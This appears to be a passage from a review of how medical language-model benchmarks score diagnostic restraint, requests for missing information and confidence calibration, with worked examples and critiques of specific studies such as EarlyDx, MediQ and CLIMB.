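Two other models judged the same claims. GPT-5 mini agreed with the main judge at a kappa of 0.788, and Grok 4.3 at 0.647. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 70 claims, with a kappa of 0.853 between them and of 0.858 and 0.810 with the main judge. The choice of judge can therefore change a single label, but it affects a model's average much less. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the rates ran from 31.1% to 77.1%, and the same two models came last and first.

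The judges seem to agree less about the strength of wording. For each claim without full support, they had to name a reason, and one option was "strength inflation", such as turning a guideline's "should" into "must". Across all 14 models, the two judges found similar numbers of these claims, 3,147 for the main judge and 3,310 for GPT-5 mini, but the main judge attributed 293 of them to strength inflation and GPT-5 mini only 196. Both counts of strength inflation may be too low, because each claim got only one reason, and a claim that is too strong may also contain an unsupported detail.

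These kappas are all for strict labels. Agreement on whether an inference is medically reasonable would probably be lower, since that requires more judgement than matching a claim to a quotation.

### Diagnoses that the record does not state

A model can score well by copying answers only if the record contains them. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) investigated how often records contain the answers, using 154,834 emergency visits that ended in hospital admission. Models received the information recorded up to admission and listed the patient's diagnoses. A judge compared their lists with the diagnoses recorded for the emergency visit.

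Li and colleagues used a language model to label how well the information available at admission supported each diagnosis in the answer key. The model found direct support, such as a scan result, for 32.7% of the diagnoses, indirect support, such as a related medication, for 37.0%, and no support for 30.4%. The main scores count only diagnoses with direct support. Any test built from real records would benefit from this step, because it removes diagnoses that nobody could have inferred at the time. However, the boundaries between labels are not sharp. When four experts reviewed a sample of 1,000 visits, at least three confirmed the model's label in 76% of cases.

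Of the directly supported diagnoses, 57% were not stated in the input. General-purpose models without extra training recovered 9 to 31% of these, and medical models only 3 to 6%. Both kinds recovered more of the stated diagnoses, 37 to 65%. A small model trained on EarlyDx recovered 56% of the unstated diagnoses and 74% of the stated ones. A clinician working from the same records recovered similar shares of both, 48% and 45%. Li and colleagues conclude that models without extra training mostly extract diagnoses from the record and rarely infer them.

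The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is doubtful. A program identified stated diagnoses by matching words, so it counted "coronary artery disease" as unstated if "CAD" appeared in the record instead. Some of the 57% therefore required no inference.

The recall figures also conflict with the paper's main results. A model that found 65% of the stated diagnoses and 31% of the unstated ones would find about 46% overall, but the four general-purpose models found between 54% and 83% of the supported diagnoses in the main results. The clinician found 68% there, but no more than 48% of either the stated or the unstated diagnoses in this analysis. The two analyses must have differed in how they matched diagnoses or in which visits they included, so the 9 to 31% recall for unstated diagnoses shouldn't be read as a precise measure of how well models infer.

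EarlyDx also doesn't account for how strongly a diagnosis is worded, so listing a pulmonary embolism as a possibility to rule out gets the same penalty as asserting it. Claude Opus 4.8 found 83% of the supported diagnoses, but only 17% of its entries matched one, because it listed almost six diagnoses per visit when the record had about 1.4. The clinician also listed more diagnoses than the record, and only 20% of the clinician's entries matched. Li and colleagues suggest letting models mark a diagnosis as suspected, which would largely solve this problem.

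### Using diagnostic criteria to set the label

Formal criteria can separate "probably has" from "has". The anaemia note doesn't meet the criteria for iron deficiency anaemia, because it doesn't establish that the woman lacks iron.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, built a test on this principle. They compiled diagnostic criteria for heart, liver and hormonal diseases. A system of several AI agents marked the evidence for each diagnosis in hospital notes, and medical experts checked the results. A case is uncertain if the note doesn't meet the criteria for the disease. Half of the notes in each of their three hospital datasets are uncertain, including 12,183 of 24,367 in the largest. The researchers probably created many of the uncertain cases by removing evidence from complete notes, since the paper describes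 "processed" notes that fail a criterion.

ConfiDx is a set of four open models trained on these notes. On the test notes from the largest dataset, the best untrained model scored 0.057 for accuracy in recognising uncertainty, while the trained models scored between 0.594 and 0.658. The models were less accurate at explaining the uncertainty, averaging 0.017 before training and scoring between 0.214 and 0.245 afterwards.

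The 0.057 score for recognising uncertainty can't be ordinary accuracy, because a model that called every note uncertain would score about 0.5. The score doesn't seem to have required a correct diagnosis either. On diseases absent from the training data, the trained models averaged 0.471 for recognising uncertainty, although none of them diagnosed more than 29.4% of the cases correctly. Such a requirement would have helped explain the low score, because untrained models diagnosed only about a fifth of the notes correctly.

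The results fit a simpler reading, that the score is the share of uncertain notes a model flags. The paper also reports F1, which combines this share with the share of flags that are correct. The best untrained model had an F1 of 0.102. If it flagged 5.7% of the uncertain notes, about half of its flags must have been correct, as random flagging would achieve when half of the notes are uncertain. The untrained models thus probably treated almost every note as sufficient for a diagnosis.

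This doesn't show that the models can't recognise uncertainty at all. On published case reports, untrained models of the same size averaged 0.40, and five larger commercial models averaged 0.52. Training improves scores on this test, but some of the gain may come from learning the test's particular criteria or learning to spot notes that someone has edited.

### Scoring restraint and coverage together

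A model can raise its support rate by claiming very little. If it writes only "she is anaemic", it scores 100% under the lenient and qualified rules. In the study by Dua and colleagues, Llama 3.3 had a slightly higher support rate than Med42 (65.4% against 63.5%), but it included only 33% of the supported facts that the doctors had chosen to report, while Med42 included 43%.

Under the qualified rule, a model can also score well by adding "could" to every sentence. Jiang and colleagues try to prevent this by separately rating how well an answer expresses uncertainty. An answer gets 2 points out of 5 if it hedges generically, for example by telling the reader to consult a doctor. It gets 3 if it names the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing X-ray, and 5 if it also clearly distinguishes established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions. This scale is sensible, but it relies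 on a rater's impression of the whole answer.

A pair of scores could make the same distinction claim by claim. The designer first writes a key of the inferences that a good answer should contain, each with the strongest wording that the note justifies. For the anaemia note, a short key could be "is anaemic", "probably lacks iron", "could have thalassaemia trait" and "could have coeliac disease". The two scores are then:

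- Restraint: the share of the answer's claims that are worded no more strongly than the note justifies.
- Coverage: the share of inferences in the key that the answer states at the justified strength.

The table scores five possible answers.

| Answer | Restraint | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the note | 100% | 0% |
| She is anaemic. | 100% | 25% |
| She is anaemic and has iron deficiency. | 50% | 25% |
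| She could have anaemia, iron deficiency, thalassaemia trait or coeliac disease. | 100% | 50% |
| She is anaemic and probably lacks iron, but could have thalassaemia trait or coeliac disease. | 100% | 100% |

A low restraint score identifies an answer that states a guess as fact, and a low coverage score identifies answers that copy, claim little or hedge everything. Designers should report the two scores separately, because an average can hide a low score. The answer that hedges everything would average 75%, with full marks for restraint and half for coverage, since "could" is the right wording for two of the four inferences. Across a whole test, the keys should include enough firm and probable conclusions that constant hedging scores poorly on coverage.

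A model could still pad its answer with remote possibilities, such as leukaemia, and be judged restrained. Limiting the number of claims would help, as it does for lists of diagnoses. Designers also need to assign words such as "likely" and "suspected" to levels in advance. If a model gives numbers instead, designers need to test their calibration.

Both scores depend on the judge responding to how strongly a claim is worded. A designer can test this by giving the judge two copies of an answer that are identical except that one says "has iron deficiency" and the other says "probably has iron deficiency". If both copies get the same label, the judge isn't measuring restraint.

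## Scoring requests for more information

A model can word every claim about the anaemic woman correctly and still give her doctor no idea what to do next. "More information is needed" is true of her note and almost every other short note, but it doesn't specify that her ferritin level is missing.

To request information well, a model has to notice that something is missing, name the missing fact, choose the fact that matters most, and stop asking once it knows enough. A reply such as "More information is needed" shows at best that the model noticed something was missing. A designer should score these four skills separately, and the scoring method depends on whether the model writes a single reply or can question a patient.

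| Achievement | Scoring a single reply | Scoring a dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a gap | Does the model flag a gap in incomplete notes but not in complete ones? | Does it ask anything before answering? |
| Naming the fact | Does a request match a fact on the designer's list for this note? | Do the questions reach the facts that the designer withheld? |
| Choosing the fact that matters most | Does the most valuable request come first? | How much does each question improve the decision? |
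| Stopping | Does it answer what the note already settles, without needless requests? | Does it answer once the evidence is sufficient, neither earlier nor later? |

A model can recognise that information is missing without asking for it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests research agents rather than medical chatbots, therefore separates replies that ask for the missing information, replies that state an assumption and carry on, and replies that show no sign of recognising the gap. A reply such as "if her ferritin is low, treat her for iron deficiency" belongs in the second group, and a doctor could safely use it.

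A yes-or-no criterion for recognizing missing information can mark a reasonable answer as a failure. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removes the second half of a user's last message and requires the model to flag the gap or ask about it. One shortened message requested a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression, and GPT-5.5 failed because it wrote a detailed plan. The paper acknowledges that a conditional answer with sound safety advice can be reasonable and that its criterion gives no credit for one.

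Jiang and colleagues propose a key for scoring how well a model names and chooses the missing fact. The key lists essential requests separately from those that are only useful. A model that makes every essential request but prioritizes poorly, or doesn't connect its requests to the uncertainty in the case, gets 3 points out of 5. A good request earns credit even if the patient can't answer it.

### What a test result is worth

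A designer can work out which missing fact matters most by calculating each one's value of information, which is how much better the decision would be, on average, with that fact than without it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability that the woman lacks iron is 0.70, and that a ferritin test is positive (meaning low ferritin) in 90% of women who lack iron (its sensitivity) and negative in 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Of 100 women with her note, 70 lack iron and 63 of them test positive, as do 3 of the other 30. The probability of iron deficiency is therefore 63/66 = 0.955 after a positive result and 7/34 = 0.206 after a negative one.

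Now suppose the doctor must either treat her as iron deficient or look for another cause, and that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The doctor should then act on whichever is more likely. Without the test, that means treating all 100 women as iron deficient and being wrong about 30. With the test, the doctor is wrong about 3 women who test positive and 7 who test negative. In general,

value = *L*₀ − Σ *P*(*r*) *L*(*r*),

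where *L*₀ is the expected harm of the best decision now, *P*(*r*) is the probability of result *r*, and *L*(*r*) is the expected harm of the best decision after that result. If one mistake counts as 1, the ferritin test is worth 0.30 − (0.66 × 0.045 + 0.34 × 0.206) = 0.20. It is worth ordering if its cost and risks come to less than a fifth of a mistake.

If the doctor instead asked whether she eats meat, the answer might point the right way only 60% of the time. "No" would then raise the probability of iron deficiency to 0.78, and "yes" would lower it to 0.61. The doctor would treat her as iron deficient in both cases and still be wrong about 30 women in 100, so the question has no value for this decision. A model should get no credit for asking it, because otherwise it could collect points for requests that would not change any patient's care.

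The value depends on the decision as well as the test. In the earlier example about iron tablets, the treatment threshold is 0.2 and a negative ferritin result leaves the probability at 0.206. The doctor would prescribe iron whatever the result, so the test has no value for that decision. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.91 instead of 0.90, a negative result would bring the probability below the threshold. Designers should therefore state the decision in the question and avoid cases where credit depends on such a small difference.

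Valuing each question separately can also underrate a series of questions. If the answers to three independent questions, each as weak as the one about meat, all counted against iron deficiency, its probability would fall from 0.70 to 0.41, and the doctor would look for another cause.

### What happens when models can ask

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned exam cases into consultations. The model playing the doctor received a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, it could either choose an answer or ask the patient for more information. A second language model, which had the full record, played the patient.

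The models never asked for more information unless the prompt offered them that option. Even then, they asked no questions in most cases, and their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they answered directly from the same opening facts. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 on the MedQA cases.

| What the model had | Accuracy (%) |
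|---|---|
| The question and options only | 36.7 |
| Age, sex and main complaint as well | 45.6 |
| The same, with the option to ask | 42.2 |
| The same, with a separate confidence check before each decision | 50.2 |
| The full record | 55.8 |

In the best version of the confidence check, the model explained what information it still lacked and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times and asked another question if the average rating was too low. Li, Balachandran and colleagues report a 22.3% gain over simply giving the model the option to ask, but this figure is also relative and amounts to about 8 or 9 percentage points.

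Asking questions lowered accuracy partly because GPT-3.5 couldn't use the answers well in the form of a conversation. When the researchers removed repeated questions and rewrote the dialogue as a paragraph, it scored 2.3 points higher than it had without asking, so its questions had obtained useful facts. Final accuracy is therefore a weak measure of how well a model asks questions, because it also depends on how well the model reads the answers, and because GPT-3.5 scored only about 10 points higher with all the information than without asking anything.

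*ALFA* (2025) deals with part of this problem by replacing only the component of MediQ that writes the questions and keeping the components that decide when to stop asking and what to answer. Differences in accuracy should then come from the questions.

Checking whether a question uncovers the missing fact is more direct. *PSEBench* (2026) has 1,362 cases that each lack a fact needed to assess a patient safety incident. The leading Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked about one question per case, while the specialised medical models almost never asked any. Llama-3.1-8B asked at least four questions in most cases but rarely found the missing fact. Scoring only the number of questions would have ranked it above models that asked a single good question.

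### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, studied the decision to stop gathering information separately from question-asking, using a benchmark in which models can't ask questions. The model sees ten possible diagnoses and receives the facts of a published case one at a time. After each fact, it either waits for the next one or gives a final diagnosis. The benchmark has 1,050 cases, with about 26 facts each.

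Scoring the timing requires knowing the first turn at which the evidence is sufficient. Feng and colleagues defined this as the turn at which only one of the ten diagnoses still fits the evidence. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol marked the turn independently, and the researchers kept only cases where all three chose the same one. A fourth model then had to confirm the choice in three separate judgements. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases and, by majority vote, rated 94% as accurately annotated. When the reviewers chose the turn themselves, their choices for a case had an average standard deviation of 0.84 turns.

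This filter makes the labels more reliable but the cases less typical. Models probably agree most easily when a single result, such as a biopsy, settles the diagnosis. The sufficient turn came on average at the 21st fact, long after many doctors would have started treatment on a probable diagnosis. The standard for "too early" is therefore stricter here than in a clinic.

All nine models often answered at the wrong time. Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases, or 96.0% when answers up to two turns early counted as on time. Kimi K2.5 answered too early in only 15.8% of cases, but it never answered in about a third. The researchers turned on step-by-step reasoning in seven models, which raised the rate of early answers to between 94.1% and 99.7% and lowered accuracy in six of them.

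Waiting for more evidence would often have helped models that closed a case early with a wrong diagnosis. When the researchers showed each model the evidence up to the sufficient turn in its own such cases, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2 to 78.4% of them, depending on the model. These rankings come from the probabilities that the models assigned to the ten options, and a model may not submit the diagnosis it ranks first.

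A second experiment measured submitted diagnoses. The researchers reran every case that a model had closed early, including those it got right, and blocked any answer before the sufficient turn. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points, and only 1.9 to 6.2% went from right to wrong. This is good evidence that closing early lowers accuracy, but it can't show whether the models could have recognised that it was too early to answer, because the researchers decided when they could answer.

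The rates of early answering are less certain. Kimi K2.6 answered too early in 17.0% of cases in the main comparison but in 49.6% in a later one on the same benchmark, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 4.8, tested only in the later comparison, had the lowest rate there, at 11.3%. But it gave no answer in 59.8% of cases, although it had helped to mark the sufficient turns, and its accuracy was only 34.2%. Designers should report late and missing answers alongside early ones.

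### Harder cases and several diseases at once

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark OncoRounds to test 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from first presentation to long-term treatment. In each round, a model could choose what information to request, one item per turn, before giving its diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

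The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available. Some models requested only one or two items before answering. Of all requests, 58.8% produced information, 17.2% were invalid and 15.2% were for results that were not available yet. The rest produced a hint pointing to a similar item.

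Models that obtained more of the information were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a more capable model may both ask more and reason better. The share of information obtained gives every item equal weight, so a model could score 100% by ordering everything. The researchers describe premature closure and similar errors as the dominant failures, but they found reasoning errors of any kind in only 89 of the 1,008 reasoning records they examined.

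*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compares models that have to ask for information with models that receive the full record. Each invented patient has one to four diseases. The doctor model can ask up to 20 questions and succeeds only if it names every disease and no others.

None of the six models succeeded in more than 10% of the interactive cases. Even with the full record, the best result was only 26%, so poor questioning explains only part of the failure. GPT-5.6, for example, succeeded in 21% of cases based on a guide to childhood illness when it had the full record, and in 8% when it had to ask for information. Models also did badly on patients with a single disease, because they often identified the disease and then added wrong ones.

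Kesmen and colleagues scored the questions themselves by comparing GPT-5.6 with a decision tree that always picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the diagnoses most. GPT-5.6 asked more questions, and each provided less information. This method scores the choice of question well, but it requires the probabilities of diseases and findings, which designers rarely know for real patients. It would also give a little credit to the question about meat, which reduces uncertainty without improving the decision.

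Asking more questions did not solve the problem. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions, it found an average of 1.3 diseases in patients who had two and 1.9 in patients who had four. The extra questions mostly led it to add wrong diagnoses. In another experiment on patients with two diseases, it found the disease that caused the opening complaint about twice as often as the other. A model that behaved this way with the anaemic woman might ask repeatedly about her periods and never suggest coeliac disease.

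### Context seeking in HealthBench

HealthBench, released in 2025, mostly tests single replies. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different scoring criteria, written by 262 doctors. One of its seven themes is context seeking, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as detecting that important clinical details are missing and asking for them.

A score for this theme reflects a reply's medical content as well as its requests for information. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, using only the criteria for accuracy and completeness. They earned 35.2% of the available points on the context-seeking questions, so a reply can probably earn a fair part of its theme score through medical content. Overall scores, such as the 65.1 that *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports for its own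 model, are even less specific to requests for information because they also include other themes.

*InclusionMed* (2026) reports more specific scores for current models, including GPT-6 Astra, on the related set HealthBench Professional. Across the ten leading models, the median pass rate for criteria on information gathering and clarification was 66.1%, the lowest of eight categories. The highest was 79.7%, for adapting to the user's context and resources. Information gathering was the worst category for seven of the ten models, although its criteria may simply be harder to meet.

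OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a more favourable comparison, in which a panel of doctors found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to ask for needed context than older models or doctors who had written replies to the same kind of conversation. OpenAI was assessing its own product, however. A model can also reduce such failures by asking more questions in general, so the result would be more informative alongside the rate of needless questions.

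### Giveaway prompts, stock requests and simulated patients

A prompt such as "What information is missing?" tells the model that something is missing, so it can't test whether the model notices gaps. The hint can matter a great deal. In MediQ, models never asked for more information unless they were offered the chance. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found that four models all scored higher on HealthBench Professional when a prompt told them to identify missing information that could change the answer. The same prompt told them to check for mistaken premises, so gap recognition may not account for the whole improvement. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) concludes that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

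Designers should therefore run each note with and without the hint. A model that names ferritin only with the hint has the medical knowledge but doesn't apply it unprompted.

Test designers should also include complete cases, where the correct reply requests no more information. For example, they could add a ferritin of 6 µg/L to the anaemic woman's note and ask whether she is iron deficient. If a model requests more information for 90% of incomplete notes and 80% of complete ones, it has mostly learned to ask whether or not anything is missing. For the same reason, the test should include incomplete notes with questions that can still be answered, such as whether the woman is anaemic.

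Stock requests are harder to catch. "Please provide a full history and bloods" technically includes ferritin, but it would fit almost any patient. One check is to score each request against the key for a different case. A request for ferritin should lose its credit when scored against the key for a patient with chest pain. If "full history and bloods" earns the same credit in both cases, the scorer is rewarding a request that isn't specific to either patient.

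Requiring the model to name a test and the hypothesis it bears on would remove most of these requests. Limiting the number of requests or deducting points for each would discourage long lists. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gives every query the same weight and acknowledges that this is a simplification. In a clinical test, requesting a colonoscopy should count against the model far more than asking about diet.

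Simulated patients can make a dialogue score unreliable by inventing answers. In MediQ, 55.9% of the patient's statements matched the record when the language model playing the patient answered freely, compared with 89.1% when it had to select from a list of recorded facts. A designer should check a sample of answers against the record and repeat the test with a different patient model. Kesmen and colleagues screened several patient models for invented findings, then used the same one with every doctor model. They also built a version with a menu of questions and fixed answers, which removes the problem but shows the doctor model what it could ask.

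Even an accurate simulated patient may give information that a real patient could not. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of laypeople with real health questions, warns that automated tests may overestimate models by assuming that users know what context to share. A simulated patient with access to the record can report a ferritin level on request, but the real woman may never have heard of ferritin, or may think her heavy periods are normal. Designers can make the simulation answer "I don't know" wherever a layperson would, and measure how far the scores fall. They should also put some of the models' questions to real patients to find out whether people can understand and answer them.

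## Eliciting confidence and scoring its calibration

If a model's confidence score matched how often the model is right, it would help a doctor decide how far to trust an answer. It would also help determine when a model that can request more information has enough to answer. Test designers commonly obtain this score in four ways, each of which estimates something different.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

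The table assumes that a model's answer for the anaemic woman is "iron deficiency".

| Method | What the number estimates | Extra cost | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number after the answer | The chance that this answer is right | One short query | Any |
| Read the probabilities of the answer's tokens | The chance that the model would write these words next | None | Only if the company releases them |
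| Repeat the question and count matching answers | The chance that the model would give this answer again | Ten or more full answers | Any |
| Ask for a number before the answer | The chance that the model will get the question right | One short query | Any |

The confidence a model reports depends on the wording of the prompt. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a question, then sent the question and answer back with a request to "rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer" from 0 to 100. A score of 100 meant "definitely certain", but a model that took "rate the uncertainty" literally would give its most doubtful answers the highest scores. Boie and colleagues divided the scores by 100 and treated them as probabilities, which is an assumption because the prompt never mentioned probability.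 It would be safer to ask directly for the probability that the answer is correct. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) elicits a different quantity, the probability that the model could answer correctly from the information it has so far.

Models compute token probabilities as they generate an answer, but companies often withhold them. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could obtain them for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5. Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single letter. In free text, a model might give "iron deficiency" a probability of 0.5, "iron-deficiency anaemia" 0.3 and "low iron" 0.1. The first wording has a probability of only 0.5, although the three wordings together give the same diagnosis a probability of 0.9.

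Repeating the question avoids this problem, because the scorer can group answers that mean the same thing. If eight of ten answers are iron deficiency, the confidence is 0.8. A related measure, semantic entropy, is 0 when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more diagnoses. Both measures miss any mistake that a model makes consistently. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,149 trivia questions that a model got wrong 16 times out of 16. The model repeated the same wrong answer much more often on some questions than on others, and its confidence before answering tended to be higher on those questions. In such cases, neither agreement between answers nor confidence before answering is a reliable guide to whether the model is correct.

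A confidence score given before the answer can differ from one given afterwards without either being wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) defines the earlier score as the probability of solving the question and the later one as the probability that the given answer is right. A model might reasonably assign a 70% chance to diagnosing the anaemic woman correctly, then answer "coeliac disease" and assign that answer a 5% chance of being right.

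Estimating confidence before the model answers can save a lot of time, unless the user needs the answer anyway. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a small program that reads the internal state of an open model produced a confidence estimate within 25 to 44 milliseconds, while the full answer took tens to hundreds of seconds.

For open models, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was right. On factual and logic questions, these predictions were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. Training the classifiers requires questions with known answers. The method also requires access to the activations, so Kale had only stated confidence for closed models.

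### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table scores four invented sets of confidences for those answers.

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.019 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.034 | 0.246 | 0 | 0% |

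Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The scorer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *n* is the total. For the model that gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.2 to wrong ones, this is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13.

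For a single answer, the Brier score used earlier for lists of hypotheses simplifies to (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is the confidence and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table gives the average score over the ten answers. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. If all ten answers have the same confidence, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from random confidence scores.

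The confident-error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong and have a confidence above a threshold, here 0.8. It is easy to understand and relevant to safety, but it depends heavily on the threshold. For example, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.79 would have no confident errors.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the average confidence in each bin and the fraction of answers in that bin that are right. A model can therefore get a low error by learning its overall accuracy and reporting that number for every answer. Suppose a model gets seven of ten answers right. If it reports a confidence of 0.7 for all ten, its ECE is 0. If it reports 0.9 for the seven right answers and 0.2 for the three wrong ones, its ECE rises to 0.13, because those confidences fall slightly short of 1 and 0. Yet a doctor could use only the second set of confidences to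 decide which three answers to reject.

The Brier score, where lower is better, usefully ranks confidences of 0.9 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones ahead of a constant 0.7 when 70% of the answers are right. It groups answers by confidence and adds two parts: the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and the mixture of right and wrong answers within it. The constant 0.7 scores 0 on the gap and 0.21 on the mixture, while the confidences of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.019 on the gap and 0 on the mixture. If this pattern held on more questions, a designer could correct the gap by replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.2 with 0, but no such correction would help the constant 0.7, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

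ECE also depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, the confidences of 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.69 over all answers, almost the same as the accuracy of 0.7, and ECE falls from 0.13 to 0.01. The last row of the table is a worse case, because the model is always more confident when it is wrong. ECE is only 0.034 with ten bins, which group 0.71 and 0.79 together, but 0.44 with twenty, which separate them.

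Adding bins can make ECE less reliable, because each bin then holds fewer answers and chance has a larger effect. Even a perfectly calibrated model that always gave a confidence of 0.7 would have an average ECE of about 0.11 on sets of ten questions, because it would often get six or eight right instead of seven. Designers should state the number of bins and questions, and report AUROC or the Brier score alongside ECE.

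### Why a next-word probability is not the probability of a disease

In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested whether token probabilities could be used to estimate the probability of disease. They converted the vital signs, laboratory results and other data of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. The models had to choose "A" for yes or "B" for no, and the researchers used the probability of "A" as the estimated probability of the disease.

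That probability barely changed from patient to patient. According to the paper, it was always between 0.323 and 0.337, although 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% an abnormal rhythm and 11% heart failure. Its AUROC averaged 0.50, so it couldn't separate patients with a disease from those without it. A conventional classifier trained on the same data did better for all three diseases.

The two methods nevertheless had similar ECEs for sepsis, at 0.07 for the token probabilities and 0.09 for the classifier. The 0.07 must be slightly too low, because the token probabilities were at most 0.337 and the frequency of sepsis was 43%, which makes the ECE at least 0.09. Even at 0.09, the token probabilities would score as well as the classifier despite being useless. They looked well calibrated only because sepsis was common enough that a probability of about a third was not far off. For heart failure,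 where about a third was far too high, their ECE was 0.21 for Mistral and 0.25 for Llama, compared with 0.10 for the classifier.

Training teaches a model which words tend to follow others in text. The probability of "A" therefore reflects how naturally that letter continues the prompt, which can depend on the question's phrasing or on a tendency to favor one letter over another. This training does not require that a third of the patients for whom the model gives "A" a probability of 0.33 have the disease.

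Asking the models for a percentage worked no better, with an average AUROC of 0.51. Both models are old, and newer ones may well estimate risk better. A designer who wants to use token probabilities this way should still check them against patients with known diagnoses.

### Stated confidence on exam questions

An older study shows that stated confidence used to reveal little about whether a model's answer was right. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 655 licensing exam questions, each in three wordings, and had them divide 100% among the four options. They report that average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers, although their table shows a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Four models were slightly more confident when they were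 wrong.

GPT-4o was right 74% of the time, with an average confidence of 64% on its right answers and 59% on its wrong ones. It was therefore underconfident overall, and its confidence was of little use for finding errors. If the standard deviations in the table describe individual answers and the confidences are roughly normally distributed, its AUROC was about 0.6.

Boie and colleagues tested newer models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They calculated ECE within each specialty and averaged the results.

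| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but clearly worse calibrated, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to calibration. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to matter. With 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 if it gave half its answers a confidence of 0.85 and the other half 0.95.

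Calibration also varied by subject. The average ECE across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and they suggest that some answers in preventive medicine may be more ambiguous. An error in the answer key would also make a model that is confident and correct look overconfident.

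Boie and colleagues also claim that an ECE of 0.10 implies that at least one in ten decisions is confidently wrong, which doesn't follow because ECE counts underconfidence too. The invented model with confidences of 0.9 and 0.2 had an ECE of 0.13 and no confident errors. Boie and colleagues measured only accuracy and ECE, so their main results can't show whether the models were less confident when they were wrong.

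The latest models make too few mistakes on exam questions to show much about their calibration. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered 97.7% of 172 questions correctly, with an average confidence of 0.93 in Spanish and 0.91 in English. It was slightly underconfident, but it made only about four mistakes in each language. GPT-6 Sol gave 170 of its answers a confidence of at least 0.90, and all of them were correct. These results are encouraging, but they apply only to complete exam questions.

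### Agreement among repeated answers

Sampling several answers to the same question often gives a better confidence estimate than token probabilities do. Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared several methods in *Mind the Gap*, using ten open models and 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. They calculated semantic entropy from ten answers to each question. On the common specialties, DeepSeek-R1-70B had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.05 with semantic entropy, compared with 0.66 and 0.17 with average token probability. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that, for small models answering questions about medical images, sampling was also better calibrated than stated confidence, and that changing the prompt did not consistently help.

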